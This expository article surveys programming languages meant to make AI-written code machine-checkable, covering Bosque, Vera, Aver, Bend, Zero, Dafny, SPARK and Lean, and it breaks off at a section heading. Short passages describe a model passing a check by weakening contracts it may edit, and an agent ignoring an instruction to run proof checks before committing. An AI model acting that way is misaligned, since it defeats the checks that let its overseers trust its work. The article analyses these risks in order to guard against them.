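# Programming languages for verifiable AI-written code

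## The question and the terms it needs

AI models now write much of the software at some AI companies, and people cannot read all of it. One response is to have a machine check the code before it runs. How much such a check can establish depends on the programming language. Some languages let any line of a program change shared data or contact a server, while others forbid this or make the programmer declare it. Researchers and language designers disagree about which restrictions are worth having and whether the language should impose them.

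### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 to its Claude models, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai reported in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 25% in October 2024. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and they may not be counting the same thing. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that its records trace to Claude, while Pichai doesn't explain how Google measures its share.

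Elsewhere the shares are lower. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By the end of its study period, it found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the codebase). The true share is presumably higher, because some AI use leaves no trace.

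Reading code has not sped up as much as writing it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But the quantity is what burdens reviewers, and Anthropic names human review as a new bottleneck. GitHub received roughly one billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

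*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through this change. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The company kept pace by merging more changes without human review. Engineers reverted changes at a stable rate, so there was no visible drop in code quality, though reverts are a coarse measure of it.

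The wider evidence is mixed. In the public repositories, humans consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the study weights by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines fell. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. It seems that people still review a good deal of AI-written code, but take more rounds per change and give each line less attention.

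Having a second model read the code helps, but it gives no guarantee. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes and estimated that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Checkable languages are meant to provide a stronger check, one that rules out a whole class of fault in every program that passes.

### An early statement of the question

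On 28 August 2019, David Manheim asked on the discussion forum LessWrong which characteristics of a programming language would allow provably safe AI. He assumed such an AI could be designed, and asked what the language must contribute to keep it safe in practice. His example was memory safety, the guarantee that a program can access only memory allocated to it, and so cannot read past the end of a list or use memory it has already released. Without that guarantee, an AI might overwrite the part of memory that holds its own reward function, the score it tries to raise. He thought the language would not need to guarantee that every program finishes.

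One commenter in the thread listed more requirements. Memory safety was the minimum requirement. The language also had to suit automatic checking and proof, which probably meant tight restrictions on side effects and mutation (both explained below) and limits on memory and computation that a tool could check in advance. Proofs had to be part of the code itself. The language also had to stay easy to write, because a safety-minded project that programmed slowly would lose to a careless one. The commenter imagined a mixture of Coq, a system for writing mathematical proofs; Rust, a language that controls which code may change which data; and Liquid Haskell, a version of Haskell whose types can carry logical conditions. According to another reply, language safety would hardly matter once people could prove whole programs correct.

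The answer assumed that humans would write the proofs. Seven years later, a model can write both the program and its proof, so "easy to write" now means easy for a model, and the question has become more practical. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) asks whether anyone would trust a system that a model had written in C, where memory errors are easy to make.

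"Provably safe" can also mean far more than any programming language could guarantee. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wants proof that a harm is impossible under the laws of physics. A proof about code covers only how a program behaves, assuming the machine running it works as described.

### Four questions about eleven lines

The Python function below settles a list of payments. Each payment records a payer, a payee and an amount in whole cents.

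```python
log = open("payments.log", "a")

def settle(balances: dict[str, int], payments: list[Payment]) -> list[Payment]:
    failed = []
    while payments:
        p = payments.pop()
        if balances[p.payer] >= p.amount:
            balances[p.payer] -= p.amount
            balances[p.payee] += p.amount
            log.write(f"{p.payer} paid {p.payee} {p.amount}\n")
        else:
            failed.append(p)
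    return failed
```

The code looks reasonable, and a tired reviewer would probably approve it. A checker has four things to find out.

**What does it change?** The function alters `balances`, as intended. It also empties `payments`, because `pop` removes each item it returns, so a caller who later counts the payments finds none. Changing a stored value in place is called mutation, and it can make a previously true fact false. Mutation is harder to track when there is aliasing, which means that two names refer to the same piece of memory. If the caller wrote `opening = balances` earlier to keep a record, Python made no copy, and `settle` has changed the opening balances too.

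`settle` writes to a file. This is a **side effect**, which is anything a function does besides returning a value. Other examples are changing shared data and calling a network. The first line of `settle` gives the types of its inputs and output but doesn't include the file write. *What am I hoping to achieve?* (2026) criticizes this gap in type systems and lists effects that its author would like to forbid in parts of a program, including network access, file access and memory allocation.

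There are several ways to close the gap. The programmer could make `settle` a pure function, one whose result depends only on its arguments and which has no side effects. It would then return the new balances and the lines for the log, and the caller would do the writing. Or the language could require an effect annotation, which lists in the function's declared type the side effects it may have. Or it could require a capability, a value that code must hold to use a resource. `settle` could then write to the log only if the caller had passed it the log.

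**How much memory and time can it use?** Each pass of the loop removes one payment and nothing adds any, so *n* payments take *n* passes, and `failed` never holds more than *n* items. These are resource bounds, which are upper limits on the memory or computing steps a program can use. A small change can break them. If someone decides to retry failed payments and changes `failed.append(p)` to `payments.append(p)`, the failed payment goes to the end of the list, `pop` takes it straight off again, and the loop never finishes.

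**Does it do what was wanted?** `pop` takes the last item first. If Ana has 10 cents and owes Ben 10 and then Cleo 5, the function pays Cleo and then refuses the payment to Ben because Ana has only 5 cents left. Whether that is a fault depends on what the bank intended, which the code doesn't record. A more serious problem is that a payment of −50 passes the balance test, so the function moves 50 cents from the payee to the payer.

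To answer the last question, a checker needs a specification, the full statement of what a program is supposed to do. Programmers can write parts of it into the code as contracts, which a tool checks. A contract may be a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, a postcondition, which must hold when it ends, or an invariant, which must hold throughout, for instance at every pass of a loop. Two sensible preconditions for `settle` are that every amount is positive and that every payer and payee has an account. (If a payee has no account, the function debits the payer and then stops with an error, so the money is lost.) A natural postcondition is that the total of the balances is unchanged, but a function that does nothing also satisfies it. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that a wrong or empty program satisfies it.

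### Static analysis, soundness and false alarms

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can't guarantee how the program will behave on others. Static analysis examines the program's text without running it, and it can cover all inputs because it works with kinds of values instead of particular ones.

The analyzer can check for one fault, a balance that drops below zero, assuming that all balances start at zero or more. It finds that the line debiting the payer cannot produce a negative balance, because the test just above guarantees that the payer's balance is at least as large as the amount. The next line adds the amount to the payee's balance. Here the analyzer can establish only that the amount is an integer, which could be negative, so it raises an alarm.

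The web form that creates payments may already reject negative amounts. If so, the fault can never occur and the warning is a false alarm. An analyzer that assumed positive amounts would avoid the false alarm, but it would also pass the program if payments later came from a source that didn't reject negative amounts. A checker is sound if it never passes a program that has the fault it looks for, though it may reject good programs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. It is harder to build a sound checker with so few false alarms that people or models don't learn to work around it.

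### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can reduce false alarms but cannot remove them for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, any non-trivial question about what programs compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The reasoning extends to behavior such as writing to a file. Suppose a perfect checker could determine, for any program, whether it will ever write to the log. Take any program *P* that doesn't write to the log, and build a new program that runs *P* and then writes one line to the log. The new program writes to the log if and only if *P* finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such *P* finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

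The theorem leaves a good deal of room. It does not prevent anyone from proving a fact about a particular program; the argument above that `settle` finishes is a perfectly good proof. Nor does it apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether the word `open` occurs in it. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the questions decidable in principle, but by a search through far too many states to be of use.)

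A checker that must be sound and must always give an answer will therefore reject some good programs. Its designers can reduce the number of good programs it rejects by asking the writer for help. The precondition that amounts are positive removes the false alarm in `settle`, but every caller must now show that it holds. A tool can also drop soundness, as many everyday bug-finders do, but then a clean report proves little.

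The remaining option is to change the language so that the hard cases cannot arise. Wuffs, a language for writing secure libraries, has no mutable global variables, no system calls (the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file or use the network), no memory allocation and no exceptions. A programmer could not write `settle` in its current form in Wuffs, because the language provides no way to keep a global log or write to it. The language's documentation describes the tradeoff as "with less power comes easier proof of safety". A restriction of this kind turns a question about a program's behavior, which Rice's theorem covers, into a question about its text, which the theorem does not cover. If a language has no way to access files, no program written in it can access one. The drawback is that Wuffs cannot express complete programs, only libraries for use inside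 programs in other languages.

### Solvers, proof assistants and what they rest on

Two kinds of tool do most of the logical work in what follows. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program, such as Z3, that decides automatically whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and the like can be true. A checker uses it by describing a failure and asking whether the failure is possible. For the payee's balance *b* and the amount *a*, the description is

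*b* ≥ 0, *a* > 0, *b* + *a* < 0.

No integers satisfy the formula, so the balance is safe. Without the precondition *a* > 0, the solver could return *b* = 10 and *a* = −50, an example of the theft described earlier. On harder formulas, a solver may run out of time or stop without an answer.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a model writes the proof and a small trusted program checks every step. The checking is mechanical, even if finding the proof takes great ingenuity. This suits AI-written code well, because nobody has to trust the model that found the proof. Verification-aware languages such as Dafny, SPARK and Verus put code and its contracts in the same text, and their toolchains check the code against the contracts.

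Every such result has a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof about a program to hold when the program runs. It includes the checker, the compiler, and the hardware. The 2019 answer on LessWrong mentions unreliable hardware as a possible concern that the writer had no idea how to handle.

### The writer, the checker and the person responsible

A language for this purpose has to suit the model that writes the code, the tool that checks it and the person who is responsible for the result, and what suits one may burden another. For example, an annotation can save the checker from inferring a fact, but the model has to write it and could get it wrong. Some objections to annotations came from people who had to write them by hand, and these may weaken when a model writes the code. Willison (2026), a programmer with more than 25 years' experience, used to resist declaring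 types because it slowed him down, but now finds them much more attractive if a coding agent writes them.

The easiest way for the model to pass the check may also be against the person's interest. If the model can edit the contracts as well as the code, it can pass by weakening a contract. Somebody then has to read the contracts, which is feasible only if they are much shorter than the code and describe things the reader knows about, such as accounts and payments. Whoever approves `settle` would have to read two preconditions and a postcondition, and would still have to notice that none of them covers the order in which people get paid.

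## The case for a new, restricted language

Supporters of a new language for AI-written code point out that existing languages were designed for people. Python offers several ways to write almost any step and lets a function change whatever it can reach, which is convenient for programmers but makes code harder to check. If models write the code, a language designer can give up that convenience. According to the documentation of Vera, which Alasdair Allan designed for language models to write, "The model doesn't need to be right, it needs to be checkable." Wrong attempts are acceptable as long as the checker rejects them and each one uses few resources.

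Checking ordinary code is often slow and inconclusive. Supporters of a restricted language blame a few features that most languages share, and argue that checking would take little effort without them. The fullest version of this argument comes from the Bosque project, whose language is older than most of the current group.

### Seven sources of difficulty

Marron (2024), in *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning*, designs Bosque for three kinds of reader. People get tired and assume that familiar-looking code does the familiar thing. Symbolic tools, such as solvers and static analyzers, overlook nothing but get lost among the possibilities. Language models don't tire, but if the text doesn't show something, they guess it from their training data. Marron's hypothesis is that much the same features cause trouble for all three. Language designers usually add features, and he proposes to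 remove them. He lists seven sources of difficulty:

1. Mutable state. In Bosque no value ever changes, so whatever was true before an operation is true after it.
2. Implicit behavior. Python's `min` fails on an empty list, and a programmer learns this only from the documentation. In Bosque, a type shows that a value may be missing, and preconditions, postconditions and invariants have their own syntax.
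3. Hidden rules. Many languages silently convert one type into another or cut numbers short. Bosque makes the writer spell out a change of type. The writer can also declare `Celsius` as a separate kind of number, so that the compiler rejects an attempt to add it to a temperature in Fahrenheit.
4. Loops and recursion. The text of a loop describes one pass, while a proof needs an invariant that covers all of them, and no method finds such invariants in general. Bosque has no loops. It provides a set of operations on collections instead, such as `map` (apply a function to every item), `filter`, `find` and `sum`. A function may still call itself, but the writer has to put the word `recursive` both where the function is declared and where the call occurs.
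5. Indeterminate behavior. Some languages don't specify the order in which a dictionary lists its entries, or what a sort does with equal items. Every Bosque expression has exactly one result for given inputs.
6. Broken invariants. Code that updates an object one field at a time passes through states in which the object makes no sense. Bosque creates or updates the whole object in one step and then checks its invariants.
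7. Equality and aliasing. If a program can ask whether two names refer to the same piece of memory, a checker has to keep track of which names do. Bosque compares only simple values, such as whole numbers and strings, and provides no way to ask about memory.

Functional languages, in which programs consist mostly of expressions rather than commands, already had many of these properties. Marron complains that they also kept some troublesome features, such as mutable cells and unspecified behavior, either because their designers wanted them to suit every purpose or by historical accident.

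The developers he interviewed strongly preferred ordinary-looking code with variables they could reassign. Bosque therefore has two layers. People and models write in a surface language that resembles TypeScript or C#, and the compiler translates it into a smaller core language that doesn't allow reassignment. Neither layer can interact with users, files or networks, so a host program has to do that and pass the data in. Like Wuffs, Bosque covers only the inner part of an application.

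### From program to formula

With the seven features gone or under control, a tool can turn a program into a formula almost line by line. This function, in Bosque's style, returns what a customer owes, or zero if the account is in credit:

```
function owed(balance: Int): Int {
    var due = balance;
    if (due < 0i) {
        due = 0i;
    }
    return due;
}
```

The variable `due` appears to change. The compiler gives each assignment its own name, which works because there is no loop that could run the same assignment twice. Two fixed values replace the variable:

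*due*₁ = *balance*

*due*₂ = 0 if *due*₁ < 0, and *due*₁ otherwise

The function returns *due*₂. To check that the result is never negative, the tool adds the condition *due*₂ < 0 and uses an SMT solver to check whether any balance satisfies all three lines. None does, so the result is never negative. The two equations describe the function completely. A call to `owed` changes nothing else and always returns the same result for the same balance, so the formula needs no terms for the rest of memory or for what ran earlier. If the function contained a loop, the tool would need an invariant, or else a new name for every pass without knowing how many passes there were.

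Larger programs work the same way. Numbers, records, strings and lists each correspond to a theory that solvers such as Z3 support. Functions that take other functions as inputs are more awkward, because the formulas that solvers handle best don't treat functions as values. Bosque lets the writer pass a small function straight to an operation like `map`, but not store it or return it, so the compiler can produce a separate version of `map` for each function passed. The restriction seems minor. In a study of large codebases that Marron cites, programmers passed 87.5% of such functions directly to a call.

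Strings and lists of unlimited length remain a problem because Z3 may search forever on them. The Bosque checker limits the size of the inputs it considers, so its search always ends.

### An order for minus one

Marron tried the checker on a sample trading application of about 2,000 lines that the bank Morgan Stanley had published. One function takes an order, tests whether there is enough stock, and either accepts the order or rejects it. A postcondition says that accepting an order must reduce the stock. In simplified form, with *a* for the available stock and *q* for the quantity ordered, the checker asks whether the following can all be true:

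*a* ≥ 0, *q* ≤ *a*, *a* − *q* > *a*.

The first condition says that the stock starts at a sensible value, the second is the function's own test, and the third says that the stock has gone up. The solver finds that they can, and Marron reports the failing input: an order with a quantity of −1. The function accepts it and adds an item to the stock. (Marron says the stock "must be reduced", but the postcondition evidently allows an order for zero items, since one of his repairs permits such orders and still passes.)

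The fault is the same as in `settle`, where a payment of −50 cents passed the balance test. The Bosque version of the trading code already had an invariant that the available stock never falls below zero, but this didn't catch the fault because a negative order makes the stock rise. A developer can fix the function by adding an invariant to the order or by changing the quantity's type to one that excludes negative numbers. After either change, the checker reports that no small input breaks the postcondition.

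The check took under 0.2 seconds for each possible error in the application, including solver startup, which is fast enough for an agent to run it after every edit. The developer doesn't need to understand proofs, because the tool returns an order that anyone can feed to the program to see it fail.

The search covers only small inputs, so a clean result is not a full proof. The checker is not sound, because it could pass a function that processed orders in batches of 1,000 and lost the 1,001st. Marron assumes that most faults also appear on some small input. He accepts the risk of missing the rest because he thinks most development teams lack the time and training to repair a failed proof but can act on a failing example at once. His evidence is a single application, which the language's own designer tested.

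In a second, smaller case, Marron asked GPT-4 to write a function that finds the largest pair of values from two lists. In TypeScript, its first choice looked for the largest value in the first list and ignored the size of the values in the second. The Bosque version of the request included two postconditions, that the first value comes from the first list and the second from the second, and an example in which the lists 3, 2 and 3, 5 give the pair 2, 5. GPT-4's first choice was now more plausible but still wrong. Running the example exposed the error, and a lower-ranked candidate passed. The postconditions alone would not have been enough, since they also allow 3 and 5, the largest value of each list taken separately. The check caught the error, as the argument for restricted languages predicts, but only because a person had supplied a good example.

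### What the writer has to state

Programmers have since released several languages for models to write in, including Vow. Vow's author remarks in a May 2026 post on Bubbles that these languages share a diagnosis of the problem but differ in their solutions. Vow programs contain contracts, which a bounded model checker tests before the code ships by searching for failures up to a fixed limit. Bosque makes a similar compromise.

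Vera requires a precondition, a postcondition and a list of effects on every function. Its introductory example divides one whole number by another:

```
public fn safe_divide(@Int, @Int -> @Int)    ← two integers in, one out
  requires(@Int.1 != 0)                      ← precondition
  ensures(@Int.result == @Int.0 / @Int.1)    ← postcondition
  effects(pure)                              ← no side effects
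{
  @Int.0 / @Int.1                            ← the code itself
}
```

Because of the precondition, a program that calls `safe_divide` compiles only if the compiler can show that the divisor isn't zero. Z3 then proves the postcondition, which is easy here because the postcondition repeats the code.

When Z3 cannot decide whether a contract holds, Vera inserts a runtime check, so a violation may stop the program while it is running instead of preventing it from compiling. Vera also requires every function to have a contract but lets the writer decide how much it specifies. In another example from Vera's documentation, a function that searches the web and has a language model summarize the result has the postcondition `true`, which any return value satisfies.

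Bend (currently Bend 2) separates requirements from code. The requirements are written as laws in `LAWS.bend`, and the model writes the proofs in `PROOF.bend`. The demonstration on Bend's website is a small game with one law, that no sequence of moves wins. The user asks Claude to make the board wrap around, which opens a way to win. The faulty change would go in if there were no law, but the law forces the model to keep trying until it has built a wall and proved that the law still holds. Because the law covers move sequences of every length, proving it gives a stronger guarantee than Bosque's search through small inputs.

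The website promises that no AI can ship a line that breaks a law, but the setup it recommends doesn't guarantee this. Users are told to add a few lines to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, including one telling the agent to run the proof check before committing a change. An agent that ignored this instruction could still commit a program that breaks a law, unless the team also ran the check on the server that accepts changes. The website also suggests asking the agent to write the laws, so keeping them in a separate file doesn't by itself put them under human control.

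Aver requires less of the writer, who puts a `verify` block of examples and their expected results next to every non-trivial pure function. The toolchain treats a missing block as an error. A block can also state a general law, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and list values to try. Aver then tests the law on up to 10,000 combinations of those values. It can also export the law to Lean, where the law becomes a theorem about all values if the exporter supports its form. Otherwise, it remains a check on the listed values. A second exporter produces Dafny lemmas, which Z3 tries to prove.

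Examples can record mistakes as well as catch them. Aver's documentation illustrates `verify` with a function that charges an account, and one of the examples specifies that a charge of −1 should succeed. The example is only a demonstration, perhaps not meant as a rule about money, but the toolchain would accept it. Bosque's checker, by contrast, found a negative order by checking a general postcondition that didn't mention negative numbers.

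NanoLang, by the FreeBSD co-founder Jordan Hubbard, also makes tests mandatory. According to *Nanolang*, a summary of the project posted by Scramblejams, Hubbard has proved the core of the language in Rocq without any unproved assumptions. The proof concerns the language itself, so users still depend on tests to show that a particular program does what they wanted.

### What the languages leave out

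Aver's author, who publishes as jasisz, decided which familiar features to leave out by asking whether a model needs them. He dropped `if` statements because pattern matching (choosing a branch by the form of a value) can replace them and lets the compiler confirm that the program covers every case. Recursion replaces loops, and functions return errors as ordinary results instead of throwing exceptions. He also dropped closures, which are functions that carry variables from the place where they were created, so nobody has to search elsewhere in the program for the values a function uses. He says that Aver is hard to write, at least for him, but easy to read, and that models adapt to it.

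The pure functions in his language turned out to be easy to compile and cache. He had set out to forget existing languages and ended up with a functional one. He and Marron started from different places and arrived at much the same restrictions. This is some evidence that the restrictions follow from the aim of checking code, but not strong evidence, because both men had decades of functional languages to learn from.

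Vera leaves out variable names. Allan's reason is that models often choose misleading names, reuse them wrongly or lose track of what they refer to. In `safe_divide`, `@Int.0` means the most recent integer and `@Int.1` the one before it. Logicians call such numbers De Bruijn indices.

The numbering is also easy to misread. It counts back from the most recent parameter, so `@Int.1` is the first of the two, as Neward notes in his catalog entry on Vera. `safe_divide(10, 2)` therefore divides 2 by 10 and returns 0, where most readers would expect 5. The compiler accepts `safe_divide(5, 0)` and rejects `safe_divide(0, 5)`. Verification cannot catch this mistake, because the contract and the code use the same order. Vera has a command that lists which number belongs to which parameter, but the person or model has to think to run it.

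AILANG, another language for models, limits the number of ways to write the same operation. Its documentation shows five ways to apply a function to every item of a Python list, and a model may pick a different one each time. AILANG allows only `map(f, items)`. Uniform code should be easier to compare and to repair automatically. AILANG also omits support for code editors, on the grounds that models don't use them. It requires programs to pass state explicitly from function to function instead of keeping it in a shared variable.

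### What the code may touch

Bosque leaves interaction with the outside world to a host program. Most of the newer languages allow it in the code but require a declaration. In Aver, a function that fetches a web page has `! [Http.get]` in its signature, the line that gives its name, inputs and output. Any function that calls it, directly or indirectly, must declare the same effect, and omitting the declaration is a type error. Vera works in a similar way and treats a call to a language model as a separate effect, so a reader can see which functions depend on a model's answer.

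AILANG can also limit how often an effect occurs. Edmondson's *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* gives an example function whose signature contains `IO @limit=3` and `FS`, which means it may print to the console at most three times and may read and write files. The function cannot use the network because its signature doesn't list network access. Whoever starts the program must also grant these permissions on the command line, so a person could run a program they had never read and still refuse it network access.

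In Zero, an experimental language from Vercel Labs, the compiler requires any function that reaches outside the program to accept a capability, a value called `World` (InfoQ, *Vercel Labs Ships Zero*, 2026). NanoLang's virtual machine isolates dangerous external calls at run time by running them in a separate process, according to Scramblejams.

These designs enforce rules through the language because a model may forget or ignore instructions in a prompt. jasisz calls a prompt "a request" and a language "the law."

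A declaration still guarantees little about what happens outside the program. Aver's documentation sums up its policy as "Prove the model, not the world." The proof model doesn't assume that a file will contain what the program has just written to it, because another program or a faulty disk may interfere. If a property depends on earlier events, the programmer has to record them in ordinary data and prove the property of that record.

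### Error messages for a model

Zero's distinctive feature is its toolchain, which reports each error as structured data, with a stable code and the kind of repair needed, such as declaring a missing name. Another command returns a repair plan that an agent can accept, edit or reject. Since version 0.3.0, the compiler reads a graph of the program stored in a binary file, and the text that people see is generated from this graph. An agent edits the graph through patches. Each patch carries a hash, a short fingerprint of the version it applies to, so an edit based on an outdated version fails before it changes the program.

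Vera's error messages likewise include what went wrong, why the rule exists and how to fix the code, with a corrected example. Commenters on the forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, were unimpressed by Zero's version. One wrote that such messages had existed for decades, and another that capabilities were Zero's only new feature. A defender replied that the messages serve agents, regardless of what human developers think of them.

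Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, describes a small demonstration of why compiler messages matter. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a guide to NanoLang and asked it for a program that draws a fractal, but the program didn't compile. He then let the agent Claude Code look at the compiler's output and the project's examples, and it produced a working version. In 2024, Marron listed the inability to check assumptions with tools as a weakness of models. Agents can now run a checker and respond to its output, which makes a fast checker with clear messages more valuable than it was then.

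| Language | Main requirement or restriction | What checks the code | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosque | No mutation, loops or reference equality | Z3, on small inputs | Proof of concept in 2024 |
| Vera | Contracts and effects on every function; no variable names | Z3, with run-time checks as a fallback | Version 0.0.157 or later in June 2026; over 300 GitHub stars |
| Aver | No loops, closures or exceptions; examples beside pure functions | Examples, with export to Lean and Dafny | Version 0.27.1; 47 stars |
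| AILANG | Declared effects; one way to write each thing | Type checker and Z3 | Version 0.3 in December 2025 |
| Bend | Laws and proofs in separate files | Its own proof checker | "Young", according to its website |
| Zero | `World` capability; errors as structured data | Compiler | Version 0.3.4; over 5,200 stars; experimental |
| NanoLang | Mandatory tests; unambiguous syntax | Tests | Released in January 2026 |

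### Prototypes with few users

The most serious objection is that hardly anyone has used these languages for real work. Most have few GitHub stars, which measure interest rather than use. Aver's launch post (jasisz, 2026) drew seven points and four comments. Zero is far better known, but its developers warn against running it on production systems or sensitive data. They changed the form of its source code three times between versions 0.1.4 and 0.3.0, and programs written as text now need conversion before they compile. Vera has a working compiler and more than 3,400 tests, but Neward finds its package registry and editor support unfinished.

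Established languages have libraries for encryption, dates and payments that many people have used and corrected. A program in a new language with few users has to do without them or call outside code, which the restrictions don't cover. jasisz answers that Aver needs no package manager because AI can write everything. That removes the dependence on other people's code but leaves more code for somebody to specify and check.

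A young checker is also a safety risk, because it has had few users to find its faults. Vow's author says that its verification, "the whole point" of the language, still needs hardening. Several projects reduce the risk by handing the logical work to an older tool such as Z3 or Lean. Users must still trust the new code that translates programs into formulas, and an error there could produce a valid proof about the wrong program. Aver goes furthest in addressing this problem. It can attach a certificate to a compiled program, tied to the program's exact bytes, and a separate verifier checks the certificate with Lean. The user then doesn't have to trust the compiler for whatever the certificate covers.

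The designers mainly reply that AI has made it easier to start a new language. Critics say models will write best in the languages most common in their training data, which favors Python and makes it hard for new languages to catch on. jasisz concedes this may be true, but points to benchmarks in which models did better in Elixir, a much less common language. In Vera's published results, the strongest models did about as well in Vera as in Python, though these results come from single runs, which vary widely. Willison suspected that coding agents make it much easier to launch a language, and he took the eventual success of his fractal in NanoLang as support.

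jasisz also has an answer for those who would wait until the tools mature, which is that the alternative is worse. Claude and Codex wrote Aver's interpreter in Rust, and he says he cannot verify all of what they wrote. "If they had written it in Aver, maybe I could."

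## The case for existing languages and for limits outside the language

jasisz compared Aver with ordinary Rust, but he had other choices. Claude and Codex could have written contracts into the Rust interpreter and proved them with Verus. He could also have run the interpreter in a sandbox, an enclosure that keeps a program away from files and networks it doesn't need. Neither option requires a new language, and both let the program use existing libraries.

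### Languages that already carry contracts

SPARK dates from the 1980s and Dafny from around 2010, so their tools have had far longer to mature than Aver's or Vera's. SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language common in aircraft and railway software. Dafny is its own language, and Verus checks Rust programs. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language.

Some of these tools have been used in industry. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that Amazon Web Services used Dafny to prove its authorization engine correct, which took experts four person-years. If models can now do most of that work, the main objection to these languages becomes much weaker.

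Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in a November 2025 talk that people should have a powerful neural network write code with proofs, and then deploy the code instead of the network. His team had the most success with Dafny, ahead of Rust and Lean, and is trying the method on the messaging app Signal. He conjectures that as networks become more capable, people will be able to extract a larger share of what the networks have learned as code with proofs, which would make very capable AI easier to control.

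The languages attach a contract to a function in different ways. Take a function that withdraws an amount from an account and returns the new balance. The amount must be positive and no larger than the balance. The new balance must be lower than the old one but not negative. In Dafny:

```dafny
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
  requires 0 < amount <= balance
  ensures 0 <= rest < balance
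{
  rest := balance - amount;
}
```

In SPARK, where the code itself usually sits in another file:

```ada
function Withdraw (Balance, Amount : Integer) return Integer
  with Pre  => 0 < Amount and Amount <= Balance,
       Post => 0 <= Withdraw'Result and Withdraw'Result < Balance;
```

In Lean:

```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Int) : Int := balance - amount

theorem withdraw_ok (balance amount : Int)
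    (h1 : 0 < amount) (h2 : amount ≤ balance) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount ∧ withdraw balance amount < balance := by
  unfold withdraw
  omega
```

Dafny and SPARK make the contract part of the function. Their tools prove that the code meets the postcondition, and they reject any call where they can't prove that the precondition holds. A payment of −50 therefore never reaches the subtraction. SPARK's tool must also prove that the result stays within the fixed range of an Ada `Integer`, while Dafny's `int` has no limit. SPARK's contracts are in a separate file, so a reviewer can read them all without opening the code.

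In Lean, the contract is a theorem about the function, and the last two lines are its proof. The conditions aren't part of the function, so another part of the program can call `withdraw 10 50` and get −40 with no error. A programmer can prevent this by making the function take a proof of the conditions as an extra argument. However, anyone can add a theorem later without changing the code, and the theorem can state anything that mathematics can express.

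Lean is a functional language, but its tools can also verify programs with loops and changing variables. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* gives the example of a function that adds up an array by updating a variable called `out`. The theorem states that the function returns the array's sum. The writer supplies the invariant that `out` always equals the sum of the elements so far. The `mvcgen` tool then produces three smaller claims: the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and it implies the theorem when the loop ends. An automatic prover proves all three. The tool can also suggest an invariant, but only as a template that the writer must complete.

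The contracts can still be wrong. A version of `Withdraw` that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract above and empty the customer's account. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* therefore goes too far when it says that a verified program needs no further testing. Dafny's developers say more cautiously in their guide that the language replaces the task of writing correct code with the easier task of writing correct annotations.

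Critics of these languages also point to the shortage of libraries. Dafny's compiler reduces the problem by translating programs into C#, Java, JavaScript, Go or Python, so a team can write the critical part in Dafny and the rest in a language with more libraries. The guarantee then covers only the Dafny code, just as the guarantee for Bosque code doesn't cover its host program.

### Familiar languages with strict types

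Andrea Griffiths, who works with developers at GitHub, has watched several experiments with languages for AI and seen no real adoption. She argues that a new language that is better for AI still has to justify giving up the libraries, tools, shared knowledge and running systems that developers already have. Models' training data also includes a great deal of Python, Java and Rust, but very little Vera.

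People who accept this argument still have to choose among existing languages, and many prefer statically typed ones, in which a compiler checks before the program runs that each operation gets the right kind of value. Peter Jiang of the data company Datacurve favors Rust because its strict compiler makes a model show that its logic is consistent. Cassidy Williams, also of GitHub, cites a 2025 academic study in which up to 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. That figure covers only errors that compilers caught, so it doesn't show how many other faults a type checker would miss.

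Mark Seemann gives a fuller argument for types in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* He says that even if nobody is going to read the code, models have reason to use a programming language instead of machine code, because languages do more than make code readable. Machine code runs on only one kind of processor, and a model asked for a separate version for each kind might not write the same program twice. C solves that problem, but Seemann rules it out because of its memory errors, even if models improve.

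Seemann then compares linters with type checkers. Linters, which search code for suspicious patterns, raise false alarms that someone who understands the code has to sort out, so they don't help if nobody reads it. Type checking needs no such judgment, because a program that fails doesn't compile. In many typed languages, a team can also make the compiler reject code that doesn't handle every possible case. Seemann doesn't think a program will work just because it compiles, since its writer may have misunderstood what the customer wanted.

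His conclusion favors familiar languages less than his argument does. He expects JavaScript or Python to win because people are used to them, but thinks a new language made for models, with as many guardrails as possible, would make more sense.

### What helps and hinders a coding agent

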